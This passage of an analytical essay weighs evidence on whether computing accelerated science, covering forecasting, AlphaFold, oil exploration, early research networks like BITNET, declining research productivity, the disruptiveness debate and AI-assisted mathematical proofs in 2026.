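Two quantities that both rise for decades will fit a line well even if neither affects the other. The number of weather satellites would probably also correlate strongly with the improvement in forecasts. Thompson and colleagues therefore also tested whether performance improved more in periods when computing power grew more.

The relationship is much weaker on this test. For three-day forecasts, a tenfold increase in computing is associated with an error 0.21°F smaller, and computing explains 37 per cent of the variation instead of 94. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, there is no statistically reliable relationship. In chess, computing explains only 3 per cent of the variation. The test is harsh because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

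Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on forecasters' own experiments. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, it can let a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour run for two and see whether the result improves. Thompson also told MIT News' *Q&A* that NOAA's forecasts improved sharply after big new machines arrived. This is good evidence that extra computing improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that computing caused 94 per cent of the improvement, because observations and science also improved over the same decades.

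Other attempts to explain why forecasts improved don't clearly isolate the effect of larger computers. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, compared ECMWF's record with forecasts for past years from a single unchanged model, which could improve only through more plentiful observations. They concluded that a better model reduced errors the most, that better starting conditions helped a great deal around 2000, and that additional observations contributed less. But a better model can mean smaller boxes, which need more computing, or more realistic formulas for clouds, which may not. Bauer and colleagues consider the causes hard to separate because they reinforce one another. For example, a more accurate model makes it easier to use satellite data, and working out the starting conditions from that data takes a great deal of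 computing.

Better software clearly accounts for much of the improvement in chess that the regression attributes to computing. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Thompson and colleagues cite a later estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. They count the software changes needed to exploit faster machines as part of computing's contribution. That is defensible, but it means the 49 to 94 per cent measures the combined effect of computing and the ingenuity that accompanied it.

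People also already expected computing to matter in these fields. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found that just under 1 per cent of scientific papers in 2024 acknowledged using a supercomputer. Even though their keyword search misses about a third of such papers, most research depends far less on large computers than weather forecasting does.

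### Oil companies and the easy wells

Oil companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes from layers of rock. To turn the echoes into a map, a computer has to solve equations for how the waves travelled. In the 1970s this was practical only for flat slices of the ground. Cheaper computing made three-dimensional maps possible by 1982, and by 1991 companies could repeat a survey to see how a field changed over time. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of about 70 per cent for wells drilled with three-dimensional maps and 30 to 35 per cent for wells drilled without them. Some of that gap may arise because companies survey the most promising places most carefully.

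The regression for BP gives much larger estimates. A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher, but with computing power held constant, the success rate falls by 14 points a year as companies use up the easy locations. BP's computing power grew by about 70 per cent a year, which on these estimates would raise the success rate by 10 points a year, not enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

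Neither number can be taken literally over a long period. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so together they imply that computing raised its success rate by 228 points while depletion lowered it by 294. Because computing power rose fairly steadily over the years, the regression can't reliably separate its benefit from the effect of time, and a smaller benefit combined with a slower decline would fit almost as well. When Thompson and colleagues looked at changes instead of levels, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power fell to 22 points. They also had to leave out Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, whose data were too sparse or unreliable.

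Of the three practical cases, oil exploration therefore provides the weakest evidence on the size of the effect, though the direction is plausible. It also illustrates a difficulty that the chip industry had. When the remaining problems get harder, better tools may mostly just maintain the old rate of success.

### AlphaFold's jump

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research teams receive the sequences of proteins and predict their shapes, which laboratories have worked out but not yet published. For about a decade, the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 out of 100. In 2018 AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, scored nearly 60. In 2020 its successor,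 AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 on all proteins in the contest, close to the accuracy of an experiment.

Earlier programs mostly searched for a shape with low energy, or assembled one from fragments of known proteins. DeepMind instead trained a neural network on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined. The network also compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two links in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough such pairs greatly narrow down the possible shapes.

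Thompson told MIT News that the growth in computing power predicts AlphaFold's improvements well. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing used for leading entries rose about 29,000-fold between 2015 and 2021. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to a gain of about 30 points. But only five of the roughly 200 papers they checked reported enough detail to estimate the computing used. The two versions of AlphaFold are among those five, so the line fitted to the five was bound to pass near AlphaFold's results.

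In a better test, described in the paper's appendix, researchers at the University of Washington ran an existing program, Rosetta, with different amounts of computing and changed nothing else. Ten times the computing raised its score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, according to the regression table. The paper's text gives 3 to 8 per cent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. At the rate in the table, a 29,000-fold increase would have added between one and four points.

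Computing alone would therefore probably not have produced AlphaFold's jump. DeepMind had found a method that could use far more computing well, and it could train the network only because laboratories had spent half a century determining protein structures and putting them in a public database. The comparison with Rosetta is rough, because Rosetta used its extra computing to try more shapes while AlphaFold used most of its own for training, but the difference is so large that the new method must have mattered a great deal.

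Progress on the CASP score accelerated. The score had hardly moved for ten years, then rose by more than 40 points in four. The acceleration was short because a score of about 90 leaves little room for improvement on a scale that ends at 100. Researchers have since moved on to harder problems that the old score does not measure, such as predicting how proteins bind to one another and to drugs.

### Weather forecasts without the equations

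Machine-learned models have changed weather forecasting since about 2022. They learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. ECMWF's model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats this step using its own predictions, to forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022 (Pinnington, 2026, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*). AIFS went into daily use in February 2025, and a version that produces many forecasts at once followed in July.

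ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's AI model, AIFS, has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than its physics model for most variables. For rain and snow, AIFS gives up to a day of extra warning. According to Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, the physics model's forecasts of temperature near the ground had improved by about 1 per cent a year. AIFS adds 10 to 15 per cent, equal to about ten to fifteen years of progress at that rate.

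The gains for tropical storms are larger. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a system that can give an extra day of warning. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of about 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's set of physics forecasts, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026). The system has also done well on storms that formed after it was built. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 DeepMind's forecasts of that year's storm tracks had been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

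With machine learning, greater accuracy also no longer requires more computing for each forecast. NOAA's machine-learned global model, in service since December 2025, uses 0.3 per cent of the computing of its physics model and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, an article for the Korean site Prism Agenda. The difference is larger at ECMWF. Pinnington's scale puts the computing for a physics forecast at 180,000 and for a machine-learned one at 0.3, a ratio of 600,000 to 1. AIFS has a coarser grid, with 31-kilometre boxes instead of 9-kilometre ones, but by the rule of eight that accounts for a factor of only about 40.

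This comparison leaves out the computing used to produce the training data. ECMWF made the reconstruction of past weather by running a physics model over decades of observations, which took 15 billion units on Pinnington's scale, as much as 83,000 physics forecasts. The reconstruction already existed, and any number of machine-learned models can use it. But the machine-learned forecasts of 2025, which take little computing themselves, depend on the large amounts of computing done in earlier decades, much as AlphaFold depends on old laboratory work. Most of these models, including AIFS, still need a physics model every day to work out the starting conditions.

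The older, physics-based method is still better in some respects. Lee cites a May 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which ECMWF's physics model consistently beat three leading machine-learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. This is a serious weakness in the machine-learned models, because forecasts matter most in such extremes, but one would expect it of models trained on the past. ECMWF also finds that AIFS tends to underestimate the strength of tropical storms, though it predicts their paths well.

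A machine-learned model can also learn a physically wrong relationship. Soon after AIFS came into use, it began forecasting blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF's staff called "rain pox". Pinnington traces the problem to soil moisture. Rain makes soil wet, but during training AIFS had learned to treat wet soil as a sign of rain. When an upgrade to the physics model changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions, AIFS forecast false showers. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight.

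Developers are working on several of these limits. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer DeepMind model, is described as having a surface grid of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres, close to that of the best physics models. It also takes in recent satellite data directly. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) goes further with a prototype that needs neither a physics model for its starting conditions nor a reconstruction of past weather for its training. The prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest observations, but so far it uses only some of those available.

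The operational record covers less than two years, so it is still unclear whether machine learning has raised the rate of progress or only brought a large one-time gain. Some evidence points to continuing gains. GenCast, a DeepMind model from 2024, had an average five-day track error of 335 kilometres in the same storm tests, so most of the improvement over the physics forecasts came after the first machine-learned models. In 2025 the physics model also had its largest improvement in more than a decade.

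The growth of small errors may eventually stop both methods from improving. Conventional forecasts of day-to-day weather are rarely accurate beyond about two weeks, and meteorologists have long thought that chaos in the atmosphere makes a limit of about that length unavoidable. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) describes a model that challenges this view. At one extra day per decade, going from two weeks to six would have taken 280 years, so success would be a far bigger break with the past than anything in daily use. The model would first have to prove accurate over many seasons of real forecasts.

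## Computer networks among researchers in the 1980s and 1990s

Nearly all scientists need to exchange ideas, data and drafts with colleagues, while few have ever needed the giant machines that weather forecasters use. In 1980 most scientists still communicated with colleagues by post, telephone or in person. Computer networks made these exchanges much cheaper over the following decade. Economists can measure some of the consequences because universities joined the largest academic network at different times, and a record of the dates survives.

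### BITNET and its uneven spread

That network was BITNET, short for "Because It's There Network". Ira Fuchs and Greydon Freeman started it in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) reports that a university joined by leasing a telephone line to connect to the network, agreeing to let a later member connect through it, and contributing some storage and computing power. Its staff could then send email, text files and programs, and subscribe to mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. Organic chemists, for instance, had a list for swapping papers and programs and looking for collaborators.

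The service was crude by later standards. Herbst, in *Networking U.S. Science By The Year 2000*, describes a White House science analyst who tried to email a draft report to the members of a committee. The members were on several incompatible networks, and delays stretched into the next day. Even so, BITNET grew to about 1,400 organisations in almost 50 countries by 1991, before the internet replaced it.

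Comparing research before and after BITNET would be misleading because collaboration was already growing. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of 662 American institutions. Collaboration between them was rare in 1975, grew every year and reached about 40 per cent by 2005. The rise began six years before BITNET, so networks can't be its only cause.

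Researchers can address this problem because universities joined BITNET at different times. Suppose two universities publish 10 joint papers a year before they connect and 16 a few years later, while a similar pair that has not yet connected goes from 10 to 12. The second pair shows roughly what would have happened without the network, so about four of the six extra papers can be attributed to it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

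The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Nearly all of the top 25 research universities had BITNET within five years, but only half of those ranked below 50 had it by 1990, so early and late members were not alike. But the directors of computing centres, not the researchers, usually decided when to join, so the date probably had little to do with plans for joint research.

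### Who worked with whom

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used this method to study electrical engineering. Its data cover 270 American universities and 16,495 papers from seven leading journals between 1981 and 1991. Three institutions had connected by the end of 1981, 66 by 1984, 183 by 1987 and 225 by 1990. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities and each year, the study recorded whether researchers at the two had published a paper together.

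Collaboration between two universities rose by about 50 per cent once both had connected to a network. The estimate drops to about 40 per cent after allowing for research spending, doctorates, postdoctoral researchers and the number of papers each university published on its own. The lower figure is better, because a growing department might both want a network and collaborate more anyway, but it is still imprecise, with a margin of error from about 17 to 64 per cent.

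Both percentages appear to be relative to the average number of joint papers per pair, but the estimates are of whether a pair published together at all. Relative to the share of pairs that did, the estimates are about 64 and 50 per cent. The abstract of the journal version, *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008), gives the same main findings but no percentage.

The effect was small in absolute terms because most pairs of universities never publish together. The increase was about seven collaborating pairs in every 10,000. The 225 connected universities formed 25,200 pairs, so BITNET would have added about 17 collaborating pairs a year, in journals that printed around 1,500 papers.

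Collaboration between two institutions did not rise in the years before they connected, or when only one of them had connected, which suggests that the network itself increased collaboration. But it was not the only influence. Private companies contributed to none of the journals' collaborative papers in 1981 and to 12 per cent of them in 1991, though hardly any companies were on BITNET.

The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three equal groups by their research funding before the network existed. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133 per cent, but there was no detectable increase between top universities. For top and middle universities, the effect was at least six times larger when the two were within 100 kilometres of each other, such as MIT and Northeastern, than when they were farther apart.

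People who live near each other can meet to agree on a project and then use the network to exchange data and drafts. This may explain why being close was an advantage, even though email saves the most time and money over long distances. Many of the collaborators in a smaller sample had once worked at the same university, often as professor and student. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that BITNET let universities divide the work, so that a top university might win the grant and run the expensive equipment while a middle-ranked one analysed the data.

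Agrawal and Goldfarb's evidence is about who worked with whom, and it does not show that engineering advanced faster. The seven journals had limited space and printed no more papers at the end of the decade than at the beginning. If BITNET had doubled the pace of discovery, the journals would probably have become harder to get into, with little change in the number of papers. Agrawal and Goldfarb also had no figures for the time and money spent on the research, and they say they cannot judge whether BITNET made it more productive.

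### More patents, but mostly of one kind

Patents have no such ceiling, so they are a better test of whether networks increased the amount of discovery. Wernsdorf and colleagues counted university-owned patents by inventors within 15 miles of each campus. They compared universities that had just joined the network to those that would join later. After a university joined, its patents rose by an average of 0.3 a year for every 100,000 local residents.

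That is 34 per cent of the average for connected universities, but the figure is so large partly because many universities hardly patented at all. A model that estimates the proportional change directly gives about 11 per cent, which is the safer number to remember. The increase came from particular kinds of patent:

| University patents | Change per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 |
| *By type of inventor* | |
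| Teams with at least one new member | +0.18 |
| Teams that had patented together before | +0.05 |
| Lone inventors | +0.07 |
| *By link to science* | |
| Cites a research paper, or a patent that cites one | +0.29 |
| No such link | +0.01 |

This is what one would expect from a network on which scientists found new partners and heard about new research. Patents by company inventors in the same areas rose by less than 1 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. That also makes sense, because BITNET was essentially for academics only, as Simon explained at the time in *Express Mail*. The comparison helps to rule out a general local boom as the cause, though not completely. Companies patent so much more than universities that an increase as large as the universities' 0.3 could go undetected.

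The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also gave universities a new reason to patent by letting them own inventions made with federal research money, and many set up offices to license these inventions. Wernsdorf and colleagues found that BITNET affected patenting even at universities without such an office, so the law is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The measured effect was a rise of 0.58 patents per 100,000 residents in less densely populated areas and 0.05 in denser ones. Isolated researchers may well have had the most to gain, but dividing by the local population exaggerates the contrast. Five extra patents are 5 per 100,000 residents in a college town of 100,000 but only 0.25 in a city of two million.

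The extra patents were also somewhat less important than the usual ones. After a university connected, its average patent received about 13 per cent fewer citations from later patents, and the wording of its science-based patents was closer to that of existing patents. Total citations still rose, so the additional inventions had some value, but a count of patents overstates how much new knowledge they contained.

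### Which scientists published more

Ding and colleagues followed individuals instead of universities. They counted the papers that 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions published each year, and checked whether the count went up after BITNET reached their campus. On average it made no significant difference, but some groups did gain:

| Group | Change in papers per year |
|---|---|
| Women | +13% |
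| Scientists 9 to 14 years after their doctorate | about +16% |
| Universities ranked 26 to 50 | +17% |
| Universities ranked below 50 | +6% |
| Universities ranked in the top 25 | no significant change |

Scientists at the top 25 universities did not publish more, but their papers appeared in journals with an 11 per cent higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. Women also gained more new co-authors than men did. Ding and colleagues suggest this was because women often found it harder to travel or move for work, and email let them collaborate without doing either.

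The version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and reports a positive average effect on output. The earlier version, which used a different sample, found no average effect, so the true average is probably not very large. The gain at middle-ranked universities is easier to believe because it matches the pattern in engineering. Both versions also rely on the date each campus connected, and nobody knows how many of these scientists were using email.

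### Distant laboratories inside companies

Companies went online later, and within them the internet helped distant colleagues most. *From wires to partners* (Forman and van Zeebroeck, 2011) uses data from 1992 to 1998 on large American manufacturers with researchers in more than one metropolitan area. On average, a pair of locations within the same firm had a 7.35 per cent chance of producing at least one joint patent in a given year. Once both locations had basic internet access, the chance rose by 1.69 percentage points, or 23 per cent of that average.

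Internet access at only one of a team's two locations made no difference. The internet also did not make patents more likely from teams at a single location or from people working alone. If it had helped mainly by giving researchers better access to databases and journals, those groups should have gained too. Forman and van Zeebroeck therefore conclude that the internet made distant teamwork easier, and they find little sign that it made researchers more productive in other ways.

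They suggest that the contrast with universities is due to how teams form. A professor has to find a willing partner, which usually means meeting people, whereas a manager can assign two engineers in different cities to the same project. Some of the joint patents may also have replaced other work. In a simple comparison of 1992 with 1998, patents by lone inventors became less common at locations that went online and more common at the rest. This is weak evidence at best, because the difference was only marginally significant and disappeared in the fuller analysis.

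### Long-distance teams and new ideas

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu asked why connecting millions of researchers had not produced the upsurge in good ideas that would be expected if such ideas come from combining what different people know. They examined 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and four million patents, and found that the average distance between a paper's co-authors had grown from about 100 kilometres to nearly 1,000.

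Their measure of a breakthrough is based on citations. If later authors cite a paper but not the older work it drew on, the paper has replaced that work and counts as disruptive. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores near the top, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores near the bottom, even though it was a huge achievement.

By this measure, 28 per cent of papers by teams in a single city were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent when team members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. After allowing for field, period, team size and the individual authors, the figures are 20.4 and 19.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues offer the remaining difference as part of the answer to their question, but it can't explain much, because even if every team had gone from working in one city to working remotely, the share of disruptive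 papers would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

Their evidence on the division of work comes from the statements some journals print of what each author did. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63 per cent of cases when they worked with people in their own city, but in only 51 per cent when they worked remotely. Their share of the experiments hardly changed. A network can evidently bring more people into a project without involving them in its planning as often as local colleagues.

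The penalty for working apart may not be permanent. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams whose members started at one institution and later worked at different ones. On average, separation cut the chance of disruptive work by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 10 per cent under the paper's stricter definition. In the 2010s the penalty faded and then became an advantage, which they attribute to video calls, shared documents and faster connections. But Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period, so it isn't clear that better tools have removed it.

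### Distribution, amount and growth

Networks clearly helped middle-ranked universities take a larger part in research and led distant colleagues to work together more. Networks probably also increased discovery somewhat. The patent study is the best evidence for this increase, but many of the extra patents it found were minor, and among life scientists the average gain was small or absent.

None of these studies finds a lasting rise in the growth rate of discovery. Even if the 11 per cent gain in university patents applied to all research, it would raise research output without permanently raising its growth rate. The gain might build up for a while, because each new member makes a network more useful to the others. The effect on patents was still increasing four years after a university connected, when the comparison ends. But once every university has joined, further gains have to come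 from better networks.

These comparisons could also miss an acceleration that reached everyone, because they compare connected universities with unconnected ones in the same year, and anything that speeds up research at both cancels out. If email helped a chemist at Yale make a discovery, and a chemist at an unconnected college read the paper and built on it, the college's progress would be counted as progress that would have happened without the network. Such benefits would show up only in the total output of science.

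## Whether science as a whole sped up in the computer age

The simplest measure of science's total output is the number of papers. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four large databases and found that the number of publications has grown by an average of 4.1 per cent a year since modern science began, doubling about every 17 years. The rate has changed several times, which they link to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

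In an earlier analysis, Bornmann and Mutz found that the growth rate had roughly tripled twice, from under 1 per cent a year before the middle of the 18th century to 2 or 3 per cent, and then to 8 or 9 per cent from the period between the world wars until 2012. The second rise therefore began before electronic computers existed. The 8 or 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because the analysis counted the works that later papers cited, and authors mostly cite recent work.

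NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, puts the world's output at 2.19 million articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024. That is growth of 4.9 per cent a year, close to the long-run average. Growth reached 7.4 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021, then fell to 4.1 per cent. About two-thirds of the ten-year increase came from China and India. China's share of world research spending rose from 5 per cent in 2000 to 30 per cent in 2024, so much of the growth in papers probably comes from employing more scientists. A count of papers also includes major discoveries, trivial ones and frauds alike. NCSES cites an estimate that paper mills, which sell authorship of fake research, double their output every year and a half.

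### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They used the same method, dividing the yearly rate of progress by the effective number of researchers, to study farming, medicine and the whole American economy.

For corn, progress is the growth in bushels harvested per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Effort is spending on better seed, through breeding and genetic modification. Between 1969 and 2009 the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of yields fell to about 44 per cent of what it had been. If both start at 1 in 1969, research productivity in 2009 was

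0.44 / 23 = 0.019

or about one fifty-second of its earlier level. The result depends on which research counts. When Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides and herbicides, effort rose only fivefold and productivity fell 12-fold. For cotton, the wider definition even turns the fall into a rise.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
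| Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), whole economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
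| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters for corn because yields roughly doubled over the period, so a 1 per cent gain added about twice as many bushels per acre at the end as at the beginning. But even measured by bushels added per acre each year, research productivity would still have fallen more than twentyfold.

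Bloom and colleagues dropped the percentage benchmark for medicine because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years (about 1.8 per decade in the United States since 1950), not by a steady percentage. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But it had risen in the decade before 1985, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. The medical figures are also less certain than the farming ones, because a trial may save most of its lives long after publication.

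For the whole economy, the measure of effort includes spending on software, books, music and films, which the national accounts group with research. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the growth in effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. At this rate, effort has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same pace. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, during the surge that computers helped to produce, and then fell again.

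### New drugs per dollar of research

Drug discovery is the clearest case of a field whose results worsened while its tools improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research "has halved roughly every 9 years since 1950" (quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts the total fall by 2010 at about a hundredfold after inflation. Over the same sixty years, companies adopted DNA sequencing, automated chemical screening and computer-aided drug design, and many such tools became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper.

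The American regulator still approved 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year, but companies spent more and more on each one. The first of Scannell's two main reasons for this rise is that old drugs still work. When a patent expires, the price often drops by about 90 per cent, and any new drug for the same illness has to be better than a cheap one that doctors already trust. Companies therefore move on to illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease, where research has always gone badly.

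The second reason is that the laboratory tests for those illnesses poorly predict what will happen in patients. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate drugs would work in people, and that a test on mice passes every good candidate along with 1 in 10 of the bad ones. Of 100 candidates, about 11 go on to human trials and one works. If faster machines let a company test 1,000 candidates, about 110 go on to trials and ten work, so the cost of trials per successful drug stays the same. If the company instead finds a test that passes only 1 in 100 of the bad candidates, only about two drugs go through trials for each one that works. Computers have mostly helped companies test more candidates, and have done much less to make the tests more accurate.

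The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity in new drugs was 11 times lower in 2007 than in 1970 but only five times lower by 2014. Cheap gene sequencing contributed, because it lets researchers find patients who share a particular genetic fault and build a realistic laboratory test for it. Many of the illnesses involved are rare, however, so the typical new drug can now treat fewer patients. Scannell considers the upturn modest compared with the earlier fall.

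### The dispute over disruptive research

Research could also be changing in kind, with fewer papers that send a field in a new direction. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, reported a steep decline across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, works on the same principle as the one Lin and colleagues used for long-distance teams. It covers citations from the five years after a paper appears:

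CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If the counts are 60, 20 and 20, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. It runs from −1, for work that strengthens what came before, to 1, for work that replaces it. The 1953 DNA paper scores 0.62, while a Nobel-winning 1965 paper that used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons scores −0.22.

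Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The steepest falls came early, before most scientists had computers. The number of ordinary papers multiplied, while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed nearly constant. That steady number may be the more important result for the pace of science, because it means that breakthroughs kept coming at about the same rate each year.

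In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that missing references distort the index. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* must be zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The 2023 averages included about 970,000 papers with that score, which a bug in the plotting software had left off a chart. Without them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappears for papers and shrinks considerably for patents. In a random sample of entries with no listed references, Holst and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references that the database had missed. Such errors are more common in older records, so improved record-keeping can make science appear to have become less disruptive.

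*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, which said only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB, the Brussels university that led the work. A reply appeared the same day. In an earlier version, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object that the critics' main database contains many items that were never research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical correction to their original data, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they point out is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

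Missing references were evidently rarer in the original data than the critics' sample suggests. But a fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences. This comparison is rough, because the corrected figure also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists. The comparison with Nobel winners sounds impressive partly because most papers score close to zero, so a small change in the index moves a paper past many others.

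Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) also argue, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, that a paper's disruption score can fall even if research has not changed. As the literature grows and reference lists get longer, later papers become more likely to cite something on that paper's reference list, which lowers its score. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

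*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline in disruptiveness. Its authors include the three who wrote the 2023 study. Many of the listed studies use the same few databases and similar indexes, so their results are far from independent. A few avoid citations, for instance by comparing the wording of patents or the features of new cars, and these are harder to dismiss. But one of the listed studies found AI research becoming more disruptive after 2014, and *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. Average disruptiveness has probably declined, but by much less than the 2023 headlines implied. Neither side has found a general acceleration.

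### What would have happened without computers

None of these figures can rule out that research would have slowed even more without computers. Suppose that increasingly hard problems would cut research productivity by 6 per cent a year, while computers raise it by 2 per cent a year. Measured productivity would fall by about 4 per cent a year, even though after 40 years researchers would be achieving more than twice as much as they would have without computers.

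The figures for the whole American economy are weak evidence that something like this happened. Research productivity fell nearly fivefold between the 1960s and the 1980s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, when computers were spreading through laboratories. But the 1970s slump in productivity growth, which had other causes, exaggerates the earlier fall.

A proper test of whether computers sped up science would need a comparison group of similar scientists who worked without them. Weather forecasters can come close by running the same forecast with less computing, but nobody can rerun the past fifty years of chemistry without computers. The benefit of computers to science as a whole is therefore unknown. It may be very large, but as in oil exploration, much of it may only have made up for the problems getting harder.

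### Old problems solved in 2026

The recent record in mathematics looks different. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one over the next 25 years. AI helped solve two more between September and November 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found it in 88 hours. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive the speed of a fluid to infinity. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen without an outside force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after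 hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit people get for the idea, but not whether the proofs are correct. The other solution was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

Something similar happened in theoretical computer science that autumn. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers by formulas that look almost the same. The determinant of a large grid takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that the permanent does not.

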